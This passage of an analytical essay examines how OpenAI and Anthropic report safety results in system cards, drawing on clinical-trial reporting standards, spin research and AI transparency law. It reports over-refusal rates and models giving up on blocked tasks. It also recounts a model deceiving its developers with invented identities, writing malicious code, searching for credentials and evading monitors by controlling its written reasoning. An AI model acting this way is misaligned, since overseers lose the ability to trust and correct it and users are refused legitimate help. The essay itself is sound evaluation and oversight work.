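The tests in system cards also change from one release to the next, often for good reasons. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because nearly all recent models scored close to the maximum on them. Readers can check this against the scores in earlier cards.

A test that is too saturated to show an improvement can still reveal a decline. If a developer stopped running the test, nobody would notice a drop from 99.9% to 97%, which would mean the model was failing 30 times as often. Reporting the score in one line of an appendix would be enough to prevent this.

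OpenAI did roughly this with its health tests. It believes that the original HealthBench is close to the point where the remaining differences are noise, and recommends a newer version for clinicians, HealthBench Professional. It printed the results for all four versions anyway:

| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 64.7 | +4.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 36.6 | +3.5 |
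| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 | +1.3 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 | 95.5 | 0 |

OpenAI prefers the version with the largest gain, which would look suspicious on its own, but it gives a reason that doesn't depend on Astra's score. It says gains on HealthBench Professional have been much better at predicting gains on other tests. Readers who aren't persuaded can look at the other three rows.

Changing a test's categories can make its results hard to compare with earlier ones, even if no results are left out. OpenAI's monitor for coding tasks used to sort misbehaviour into six categories and now uses 11, "to be more comprehensive". This can distort comparisons with earlier cards, though not the comparison between Sol and Astra, which were both monitored using the same categories. If the five added categories accounted for a third of all flags, a model that behaved like its predecessor would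 appear to have 50% more flags than the predecessor's card reported. OpenAI could keep the results comparable by also reporting the total for the original six categories.

OpenAI's general warning that scores from different cards are not comparable has a similar but broader effect, because readers can compare a new model only with the older models OpenAI chose to retest.

COMPare counts a declared change as correct reporting, which is a good starting point for system cards. The rule should probably be stricter for developers, because a phrase such as "to be more comprehensive" is easy to write. A reason is convincing if it would hold whatever the new model had scored, and more convincing if the old measure appears beside the new one. Outsiders can look for undeclared changes by treating the previous card as a protocol, listing its tests and marking each one as repeated, replaced with a reason,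 or missing. This would catch tests that a developer had quietly dropped, but not tests that it had never published.

### Bad news in summaries and change logs

A result can be in the card but missing from the summary, which is the part most people read. OpenAI's summary of Astra's safety has seven points, and the one on alignment includes the halving of serious flags in coding tasks. The increase in flags for searching for credentials appears only in the body of the card, in one sentence at the end of a paragraph about milder flags, after a list of the categories that had improved, and no figure is given. A company about to give Astra access to its own systems would want to know about this increase more than about most of the improvements.

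The summary also omits the most alarming outside finding. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra wrote malicious code for an outside project and invented identities to deceive its developers. OpenAI could reply that the exercises were artificial and didn't compare Astra with Sol, so they don't contradict its statement that Astra is better aligned than Sol. That is a reasonable defence of the statement, but a weaker one for leaving out the finding. The summary does include some bad news, since two of its seven points concern Astra's dangerous hacking ability and the greater difficulty of monitoring its reasoning.

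Anthropic has reported several declines in its summaries. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports, within the first two pages of its summary, "some regressions" in answers to people discussing suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement on child safety. Anthropic adds that changes to the system prompt on its own website largely dealt with these problems. Businesses that use the model through the API write their own system prompts, so they may not have benefited from these changes.

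Anthropic's summary for the next version, Fable 5.1, described the harmlessness results as mixed, and they included some large declines. In long conversations about biological weapons, the share of safe responses fell from 94% to 73% through the programming interface, so failures became more than four times as common. On Anthropic's website, it fell only from 92% to 89%. For requests about tracking and surveillance, the share fell from 96% to 73%. Anthropic deserves credit for indicating a problem in the summary, but readers had to check the tables to learn its size.

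Developers also correct their cards after release, and a change log makes these corrections visible. OpenAI's log for Astra has dated entries that start six days after the release. One records the corrected health scores, but not the old values or what was wrong with the configuration. Another records that, "to reduce confusion", OpenAI removed a chart comparing two measures. Readers of the current card can't judge whether the chart was confusing because they can't see it.

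Anthropic's log for Fable 5 covers changes made two days after release. Most are small, such as corrections to figures with the wrong model name. One reflects a change to the product. A safeguard against using Fable to build competing AI systems now sends such requests to an older model. Anthropic kept its discussion of how the first version of this safeguard related to the model's welfare, and added a note that the discussion described the earlier version. It deleted a footnote about alignment that it considered no longer relevant. An archive of every dated version would let readers check such judgements.

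### Over-refusal as a side effect

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. Any fall in harmful answers could therefore come with more over-refusal, and a claim that reports only the fall leaves out this possible side effect.

Suppose Larch 2 gives harmful answers to 2.5% of fraud requests, down from 10% for Larch 1, as announced, but refuses 12% of harmless questions about fraud, such as how to recognise a fake invoice, up from 2%. If 100 of every 10,000 questions about fraud come from fraudsters, Larch 2 would give 7.5 fewer harmful answers and turn away 990 more honest people, or 132 for each harmful answer avoided. That probably isn't a good trade for questions about fake invoices, though it might be for questions about nerve agents. To work this out, readers need both rates for both models and some idea of how common the harmful requests are.

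OpenAI and Anthropic both test for over-refusal. OpenAI reports that Astra made a "Pareto improvement" over earlier models, meaning it did better on harmful requests without doing worse on legitimate ones. OpenAI supports this with a chart that plots the two against each other, which is the right comparison, but the text of the card gives no rates. Anthropic tests harmful and harmless requests separately, and its summary for Fable 5 describes over-refusal as "very low".

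Refusal rates don't capture every way that safeguards can make a model less useful. When Fable 5's new safeguards detect a request on a topic such as cybersecurity, Anthropic's apps pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user. A harmless request that triggers the safeguards by mistake gets an answer from a weaker model, so a count of refusals would not include it. OpenAI has trained Astra to respond more cautiously when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk, so an over-refusal rate measured on ordinary users would not apply to someone OpenAI had wrongly flagged.

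Giving up is the equivalent of over-refusal for models that carry out tasks. In OpenAI's test of how models react when an automated reviewer blocks an action, a model passes whether it finds a safer way to do the job or stops. Every task in the simulated offices could be completed safely, yet OpenAI's table of results lists only the bad outcomes. Astra's low rate of unintended outcomes would be less impressive if it had left many more tasks unfinished than Sol. The ExploitGym test with the planted target comes closer to pairing a safety result with a measure of completed work. Astra never attacked the forbidden target, and it solved 1.3% of the assigned problems legitimately. That rate is low because OpenAI had chosen the hardest problems, but it shows that Astra attempted at least some of them.

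Medicine has the reverse problem, since trial reports emphasize benefits and neglect harms. The CONSORT group issued an extension on harms in 2004, but trial authors applied it inconsistently. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) replaced it by changing 13 items of the main checklist and adding three. Authors should now define their outcomes for both benefits and harms in advance, and report results for both in the abstract. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) built much of this into the main checklist, so authors no longer need a separate document to remind them.

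*Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* reports that only 14 of 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery fully defined their outcomes for both benefits and harms, and only 10 adequately summarized both. For a safety claim, the equivalent of the rule for abstracts would be to print the over-refusal rate in the same sentence or table as every mention of the fall in harmful answers.

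### Registering model tests in advance

A developer could preregister a safety test in an afternoon by writing down the comparator, the settings, the grader, the number of runs and the primary outcome, and depositing the plan with an outside body before running the test on the new model. The prompts could stay secret if the developer deposited only a cryptographic hash of them, which is a short code calculated from the file. The code changes if anyone alters a single character, so an auditor who later received the prompts could recalculate it and confirm that they were the originals.

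Machine learning researchers have tried something similar for academic papers. At a NeurIPS workshop in 2020, reviewers judged proposals before the authors had run their experiments. By 2021, more than 300 journals in various fields offered this kind of review, according to Turner and colleagues, though few major medical journals did. For AI tests, Reuel and colleagues include preregistration in their list of what a full evaluation report should cover. They left it out of their database because they wanted only items that developers already publish, and they suggest linking to separate registration systems instead.

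Developers already commit in advance to safeguards for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which describes levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires, before Astra existed, so when it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it could not easily claim that this level had never mattered. But the framework doesn't specify which safety comparisons a launch post will include, so it does little to prevent selective reporting of improvements.

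Preregistration would also be easier to evade than in medicine, because a developer can run a test overnight, see that the new model does well, and register the plan the next morning, while a drug company can't secretly run a five-year trial before registering it. An outside tester who holds the prompts, and receives the model only after registration, would prevent this. The developer could still register an easy test or a weak comparator, or train the model on prompts much like the registered ones. Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the plan with the report, as COMPare found.

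A strict rule could do harm if it discouraged unplanned tests. OpenAI wrote the ExploitGym test with the planted target in response to the Hugging Face incident, and the result is useful to readers. CONSORT 2025 allows trial authors to report outcomes that were not in the plan, provided that they identify them and give the reason.

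## Favourable wording in summaries and announcements

A developer can publish every result and still give readers the wrong impression through the wording of its summary. Medical researchers call such wording spin. Isabelle Boutron and her colleagues defined it in 2010, in a study of trials whose primary outcome showed no significant benefit. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* quotes their definition of spin as the use of reporting strategies, "from whatever motive", to present the treatment as beneficial anyway or to distract readers from the result. Boutron's team accepted that the cause could be ignorance, unconscious bias or deliberate deception. Anyone can check for spin by comparing the wording with the data, without knowing the writer's intent.

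The team found spin in 49 of 72 abstracts (68%) and 44 of 72 main texts (61%), according to *"Spin" in wound care research*. Rates in later studies of other fields varied widely. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* reports spin in 40 of 51 abstracts (78%), *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* in 31 of 59 articles (53%), and *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* in 25 of 71 trials (35%). The most common form of spin in the myeloma trials was optimistic language, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging".

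*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* lists ten strategies from Boutron's classification. Most have a close counterpart in model releases:

| Strategy in a trial report | Counterpart in a model release |
|---|---|
| Claiming that two treatments are equivalent because the difference was not significant | Calling two models "comparable" because a small test found no significant decline |
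| Focusing only on the significant results | Leading with the tests that improved |
| Presenting a subgroup result as a benefit | Featuring the one category of harm that improved |
| Reporting how patients on the new drug changed, without the comparison group | Reporting how much a system prompt helped the new model, without the old model's result |
| Admitting the disappointing result, then emphasising the benefits | Reporting a decline, then reassuring readers with other tests |
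| Using the placebo group of another trial | Using an old model's score from an earlier card |

The original classification requires a primary outcome, which system cards don't name. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) uses a version that covers all trials, including successful ones, and fits system cards better. This version counts any undue emphasis on a treatment's benefits and any unsupported claim of safety.

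### Whether spin changes readers' minds

Boutron's team tested the effect of spin in a randomised trial called SPIIN, published in 2014. They rewrote abstracts of cancer trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes to remove the spin, then gave each of 300 clinicians either an original or a rewritten abstract. Clinicians who read an original, with spin, rated the treatment's benefit 0.7 points higher on average on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was small, and the 95% confidence interval only just excluded zero.

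Patients and carers reacted more strongly to spin in news stories. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) compared real stories containing spin with versions rewritten without it. In each trial, spin raised readers' estimates of how likely the treatment was to help by about two points out of ten.

But *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* (Shinohara et al., 2017) found no significant effect on how beneficial Japanese clinicians thought a treatment was. The two versions of the abstract differed in the conclusion, so clinicians in both groups could read the actual results just above it. If that explains the difference, including the figures in a summary would protect readers from being misled by favourable wording. None of these experiments involved claims about AI models, so the size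 of the effect for such claims is unknown.

### How spin reaches the news

Yavchitz and colleagues looked for spin in 70 press releases about randomised trials. Spin appeared in 26 of the 28 press releases (93%) for articles with spin in the abstract's conclusion, and in 7 of the other 42 (17%). Press officers were no more likely than other writers to add spin, and commercial funding made no clear difference. Of the 41 trials with news coverage, 17 had spin in the abstract, and for 16 of those the same spin appeared in both the press release and the news.

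Assessors who read the full articles judged 54% of the treatments beneficial, while those who read only the press releases judged 79% beneficial. The abstract was the only factor still associated with spin in the press release after the researchers adjusted for the journal and the trial's size, but the study was observational, so it can't prove that the abstracts caused the later spin. A system card's summary has much the same role as an abstract, so correcting it would probably help more than criticising journalists.

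Unfavourable results can reach the news in the same way. The day after Astra's release, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) described the model in its headline as "better at hiding". OpenAI had listed the decline in monitorability (how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour) as a separate point in its overview.

Favourable wording is also common in research on AI. *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, presented by Yuan and Tan at the Peer Review Congress, examined 423 medical AI papers from 2023. In 56%, the abstract's conclusion focused selectively on significant results, and 24% recommended clinical use although the study had not tested the system on outside data. Strong statements such as "clearly shows" appeared in 71%, but this figure does not measure spin, because some results are clear.

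### OpenAI's overview of Astra

The wording of OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's executive summary for Claude Fable 5.1 can be compared with the data in the same way. Two documents can't show how common spin is across the industry, or whether these companies do better or worse than others. The method works only on companies that publish their tables, so it can make an open company look worse than a secretive one. It also involves judgement, and the trained assessors in Yavchitz's study agreed only moderately on what counted as spin.

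In the overview's seven points, OpenAI uses "significant" or "significantly" ten times. Six uses describe Astra as an improvement on earlier models, one describes its increased hacking ability, and three describe the company's own efforts, such as the computing power used for monitoring. None comes with a statistical test or a confidence interval. OpenAI writes "statistically significant" in the card when it means the technical sense, so "significant" in the overview probably means "large". Readers of scientific papers could easily take it in the statistical sense.

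For jailbreaks, the word is justified in both senses. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of high-risk biology prompts (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 8.1%) and Astra refused 97.3% (95.6% to 98.7%). The intervals for the two models are far apart in all five categories, so the gap is certainly not noise, although it may be exaggerated because the prompts were aimed at older models.

The claim about workplace tasks is harder to check. OpenAI wrote that Astra is "significantly less likely to perform misaligned and potentially destructive actions", and its examples included data loss and circumvention of controls. With the default confirmation policy, the overall rate of unintended outcomes fell, but the rate of destructive actions was 0.0% for both models, and circumvention of restrictions fell only from 0.2% to 0.0%. A drop to zero is significant at the usual 5% level only if the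 earlier model failed at least six times. At a rate of 0.2%, that would take about 3,000 runs, and the card doesn't give the number of runs. Without the policy, destructive actions fell from 2.9% to 0.0%, so OpenAI's claim describes the model alone better than the product with its default policy.

The "Pareto improvement" on harmful and harmless requests that OpenAI claimed is the result of its general test. In biology, Astra refused more harmless requests:

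| Biology test in OpenAI's card | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses to severe requests | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe responses to dual-use requests | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Over-refusal of harmless requests | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused in SecureBio's test, with safeguards | 1% | 4.7% |

In the body of the card, OpenAI describes the change in its own biology test as "a slight regression in overrefusals" alongside "a substantially improved safety bar". Both descriptions are defensible, because over-refusal doubled but rose by only 1.1 percentage points, while unsafe responses to severe requests fell by 5.5 points. But a biologist who read only the overview would expect fewer unnecessary refusals, when the model would probably produce more.

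OpenAI was most candid about monitorability, although it used milder language in the overview than in the card. It wrote in the overview that monitorability "has decreased" and that Astra is "more capable" of controlling its written reasoning, but in the card it called the decrease "substantial" and Astra "significantly more able" to control its reasoning. It measured this control by telling the models to write their reasoning in odd ways, such as alternating capital and small letters. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. This is one of the largest changes in the card, but in this point of the overview OpenAI used "significant" only to describe its own investigations.

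The overview also accurately reassures readers that findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. But OpenAI also found less informative reasoning even when nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. Sometimes merely knowing about a monitor led Astra to try to evade it, which Sol did not do.

A second reassurance is that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol in alignment tests. The tests that examined actions support this claim. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many serious flags, but OpenAI identified misbehaviour there by judging the model's written reasoning, so the drop could partly reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The overview lists the halving in point three and the decline in monitorability in point five, without warning that one might affect the other.

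Not every omission favours OpenAI. The overview leaves out that monitors that could see only a model's actions worked better on Astra than on Sol. In one test, they worked better because Astra hid stolen figures less skilfully.

### Anthropic's summary of Fable 5.1

Anthropic used more restrained language, writing that the model gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests (those with no earlier conversation) "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". Through the API without a system prompt, the failure rate was 5.3%, compared with 2.9% for Mythos 5 and 3.7% for Opus 5. The increase over Mythos 5 is 2.4 percentage points (interval 1.7 to 3.2), or 83% more failures. "Somewhat" describes the absolute increase better than the relative one.

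Anthropic has some grounds for mild wording, because it grades this test strictly and many of the failures were responses that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. The summary also mentions that safety instructions on Anthropic's website improved the new model's handling of harmful requests. The instructions cut its failure rate to 0.47%, compared with the same model without them. The older Fable 5 had a rate of 0.46% with its own instructions, so website users got about the same protection as before.

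Other phrases conceal more. In multi-turn tests (longer conversations), the new model performed "about as well as Mythos 5, with some differences", but those differences included the large declines on biological weapons and surveillance. Anthropic also wrote that the model refused malicious computer tasks at rates "comparable to recent Claude models". When the models operated a computer's graphical interface or command line, Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse 14.3% of harmful tasks, the same as Mythos 5 but more than twice the 6.3% for Opus 5. Anthropic mentions Opus 5's better result in the body of the card but not in the summary. On malicious coding requests, Mythos 5.1 did better, with a failure rate of 9.7% compared with 16.4% for Opus 5.

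The least accurate use of "comparable" is in the body of the card. Anthropic concluded that the model "performed comparably" to Mythos 5 on single-turn requests related to disordered eating, but its failure rate was 4.3%, compared with 2.1% for Mythos 5. Based on the margins in the table, the interval for the increase is about 1.0 to 3.4 points, so the increase is statistically significant. Anthropic did name disordered eating elsewhere in the card as a contributor to the overall decline, so carelessness is a more likely explanation than concealment.

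### One standard for improvements and declines

When OpenAI reported Astra's results on images, it mentioned statistical significance only for the decline on hate. Likewise, in an appendix on two smaller models, it reported that GPT-6 Luna scored higher on five of six tests for users under 18 and dismissed the sixth result, a decline on self-harm, as nonsignificant.

Anthropic did something similar in its summary, where it described the new model's net score on factual questions as slightly below Mythos 5 "(within error bars) but ahead of all other Claude models", mentioning error bars for the deficit but not for the lead.

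Holding declines to a stricter standard than improvements can make a new model appear safer than the old one when it isn't. Suppose that Larch 1 and Larch 2 are equally safe and the company tests them in ten categories. By chance, Larch 2 will look better in about five and worse in about five. If the company reports every improvement but only those declines that are statistically significant at the usual 5% level (two-sided), readers will see an average of five improvements and 0.25 declines (10 × 2.5%). If both must be significant, readers will see an average of 0.25 of each.

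If Larch 1 fails on 10 of 200 prompts and Larch 2 fails on 18, failures have risen by 80%. The increase is not statistically significant, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in failure rate runs from a decrease of one percentage point to an increase of nine. A company that calls these models equivalent makes the first error in Boutron's list, because the data are compatible with both no change and a nearly threefold increase.

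The remedy is to apply the same rule in both directions and print the figures. Some of the sentences would then change a good deal, and others hardly at all:

| Published wording | Wording under one rule |
|---|---|
| Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" | Astra refused 91.5% to 98.3% of jailbreak prompts across five categories, and Sol 5.8% to 59.0%. All five differences are statistically significant. |
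| Astra is "significantly less likely" to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions | With the default policy, unintended outcomes fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. The rate of destructive actions was 0.0% for both models. |
| Astra's monitorability "has decreased" | Astra's monitorability has decreased substantially. It controlled its reasoning on request in 60.9% of cases, and Sol in 16.1%. |
| Fable 5.1 gave undesirable responses "somewhat more often" | Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave undesirable responses to 5.3% of harmful requests, up from 2.9% for Mythos 5. |
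| Fable 5.1 "performed comparably" on disordered eating | Fable 5.1's failure rate on disordered eating doubled from 2.1% to 4.3%, a statistically significant increase. |

For the images, OpenAI would have to state which improvements were significant, or describe all the nonsignificant changes, whether better or worse, as inconclusive.

OpenAI and Anthropic already describe some score changes neutrally, whether the scores rose or fell. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Sol and Luna performed comparably to their predecessors in long simulated conversations about mental health and that the differences were not significant, without singling out the declines. Anthropic treated a fall from 89% to 84% in appropriate responses on child safety as within the margin of error. It also called the new model's overall performance on suicide and self-harm "comparable", although the model's score in long conversations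 had risen from 54% to 60%.

An omission alone is not spin, because a summary has to leave things out. For example, OpenAI said in the overview that it monitors all of Astra's tool use in its external deployment. In the card, it added that for some API requests the monitor can send alerts but can't automatically pause the conversation. Most readers of a two-page summary don't need that detail, though developers do.

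One way to tell spin from a fair summary is to swap the models' names and ask whether the writer would have used the same words. If Fable 5.1 had cut the failure rate from 5.3% to 2.9%, "somewhat less often" would be an unusually modest description.

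## Existing reporting standards, laws and how well they are followed

Since 2025, researchers have published several standards for reporting AI tests, and new rules in California and the European Union require developers to publish some safety information. Nearly all of these standards and rules concern either a single test result or the risk of a catastrophe. Few rules besides general consumer law apply to a company's claim that its new model gives 75% fewer harmful answers.

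### Four reporting standards

The most detailed standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and applies only to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with scored answers. It has 28 criteria, but no single test has to meet more than 23 because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for model graders.

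Many of the criteria cover details that safety claims tend to omit. A developer has to state the exact model version, which safeguards were active, the number of questions and runs, and the uncertainty in the score. If a model did the grading, the developer has to state whether anyone compared its judgements with those of people or other graders. The developer also has to give an example question, explain what result would rule a danger in or out, and state how much time its staff had to interpret the results before release. If any of these details could help an attacker, the developer can show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

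STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could satisfy it by fully describing a poor test. CONSORT has the same limit.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. Access matters because a tester with two days and a filtered model will find fewer faults than one with three weeks and an unfiltered model.

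*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) argues that model cards are too long to write or read, and proposes a short form that lists each test with its metric and score. The form has a section for safety and would appear wherever people download or use the model. Developers would update it with every major version. It is easy to fill in because it doesn't require any particular test. In the paper's sample card for a small open model, the safety section has only one row, a score of 80.6 on a combination of six datasets, which doesn't show which kinds of harm the model handled badly.

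Despite the similar name, the Evaluation Cards of June 2026 are mainly software, which Reuel and colleagues built to collect published results and flag missing settings, thin documentation, who reported each result, and whether different scores for the same model came from comparable set-ups. The software gives no grades because it is meant to show readers what is missing.

| Standard | What it covers | How it treats a claimed improvement |
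|---|---|---|
| STREAM | One chemical or biological benchmark | Requires a human baseline or, failing that, another comparison point, which can be an older model |
| Audit Cards | The circumstances of one evaluation | No specific requirement |
| EvalCards | A model's scores on whatever tests the developer ran | No specific requirement, though readers could compare two cards |
| Evaluation Cards | Published scores from many sources | Flags differences in set-up between reports on one model, not between two models |

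None of the four requires a developer to report both models' failure rates, test them under the same settings and give a confidence interval for the difference. The company behind the invented Larch models could fill in all four correctly for Larch 2 and still announce "75% fewer harmful answers" without a baseline. CONSORT is different because a randomised trial has at least two groups, so its main result is already a comparison. The AI standards developed from benchmark scores, which describe one model at a time. STREAM is also meant for judging whether a model has a dangerous capability, which a developer can do without knowing whether the previous model was worse.

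### How releases measure up

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three documents from spring 2025 with STREAM. They scored every chemical and biological benchmark in each document, and counted a criterion as met if the developer had satisfied it at least partly:

| Document | Criteria met on its best-reported test |
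|---|---|
| OpenAI's card for o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's card for Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were each met by at least one of the documents, so a developer could improve a good deal by copying its competitors. No document met the other seven. The most notable gaps were example questions, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and which findings would have changed the developer's conclusion.

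The three companies published these documents before STREAM existed, so the comparison is a baseline, not a measure of compliance. Reed and colleagues also picked companies that were already among the most open. All three researchers had helped write the standard, so they had an interest in finding it useful, but they asked the companies to comment on their judgements before finalising them.

In one of their examples, OpenAI's card lists the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggests that the newer model was no more dangerous. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Both models had probably reached the ceiling of the easier version. SecureBio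 published its recommended method after the card, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but a warning that the easier format might hide a difference would have helped readers.

Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better at these tasks but not whether it was good at them. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. An older model is therefore a poor baseline for judging how dangerous a new one is, even if it is the natural one for judging whether safety has improved.

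Reuel and colleagues used the Evaluation Cards software to get a broader but less detailed picture, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature setting. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for, and no benchmark had a link to a preregistered plan.

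Both the developer and an outside party had reported a score for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. In 94 of the 181 cases (52%) where different organisations had scored the same model on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the software's 5% threshold. That threshold ignores sampling error, so some of these differences may be noise.

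These figures probably exaggerate how secretive developers are, since a setting can also be missing because the software failed to capture it. The collection relies mostly on public leaderboards and common testing tools, so it is a poor guide to the private tests behind most claims in system cards. Still, both studies found that developers often leave out how they prompted and configured the model. Without those details, an outsider who gets a different result can't tell whether the developer was wrong.

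Information about the testers is even scarcer. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on each part of an audit card. The average score was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what they had tested (1.25). They did worst on access and resources (0.35) and on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15), which 17 of the 20 did not mention. Scores also varied within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44.

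Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that others could clearly verify or refute, so it may be premature to discuss who should audit them. This criticism applies to the claim "significantly safer", but less to many figures in system cards, which outsiders could check if they had the prompts and settings.

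### California's transparency law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places more duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card. The Act doesn't specify a format, a baseline for comparison or any statistics.

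Under the law, a frontier developer "shall not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead the public about whether it follows its own published safety framework. Statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances" are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

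The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

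The rule therefore doesn't cover most claims that a model gives fewer harmful answers, such as a misleading figure about fraud, self-harm or eating disorders. It probably would cover OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of high-risk biology jailbreaks, because those refusals are part of how the company manages the risk of biological weapons. Even then, the attorney general would have to show that an omission, such as not saying where the prompts came from, made the statement materially misleading and that the company had no reasonable basis for the statement.

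### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

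Signatories send a detailed report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This would fill one of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found, but only for the regulator. Signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

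The Code lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier, fully assessed one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin of error, on quick tests of relevant capabilities. These tests measure what models can do, not how often they refuse, so a developer could meet this condition even if its new model gave more harmful answers.

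The Code has no general ban on misleading the public. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include giving misleading information in reply to a formal request. That ground does not cover what a developer tells the public in a launch post.

### Consumer protection law and the FTC inquiry

American consumer law is older and vaguer, but it covers ordinary safety claims. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Since 1983, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. Companies also need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. If an advertisement implies that tests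 support the claim, the company must have those tests.

In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing found the tool was only 53% accurate on general-purpose writing. Workado agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence, but paid no fine. The FTC usually can't obtain one for a first violation of Section 5.

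The other case is closer to a model release. Pieces Technologies, which sold software that summarised hospital records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain what such figures meant and how it had calculated them whenever it advertised them. Under the same terms, an AI developer that advertised a rate of harmful answers would have to define a harmful answer and describe its test.

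Consumer law may also encourage vague safety claims. Courts tend to excuse general praise that no reasonable customer would take literally, so "significantly safer" is harder to challenge than "53% fewer serious flags", and a cautious lawyer might prefer the vaguer wording.

The FTC is also investigating AI companies under consumer law. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The subpoenas are not a finding that either company deceived anyone, but the inquiry could set an important precedent if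 the FTC decides what evidence a developer needs before calling a model safer.

### Checklists with and without enforcement

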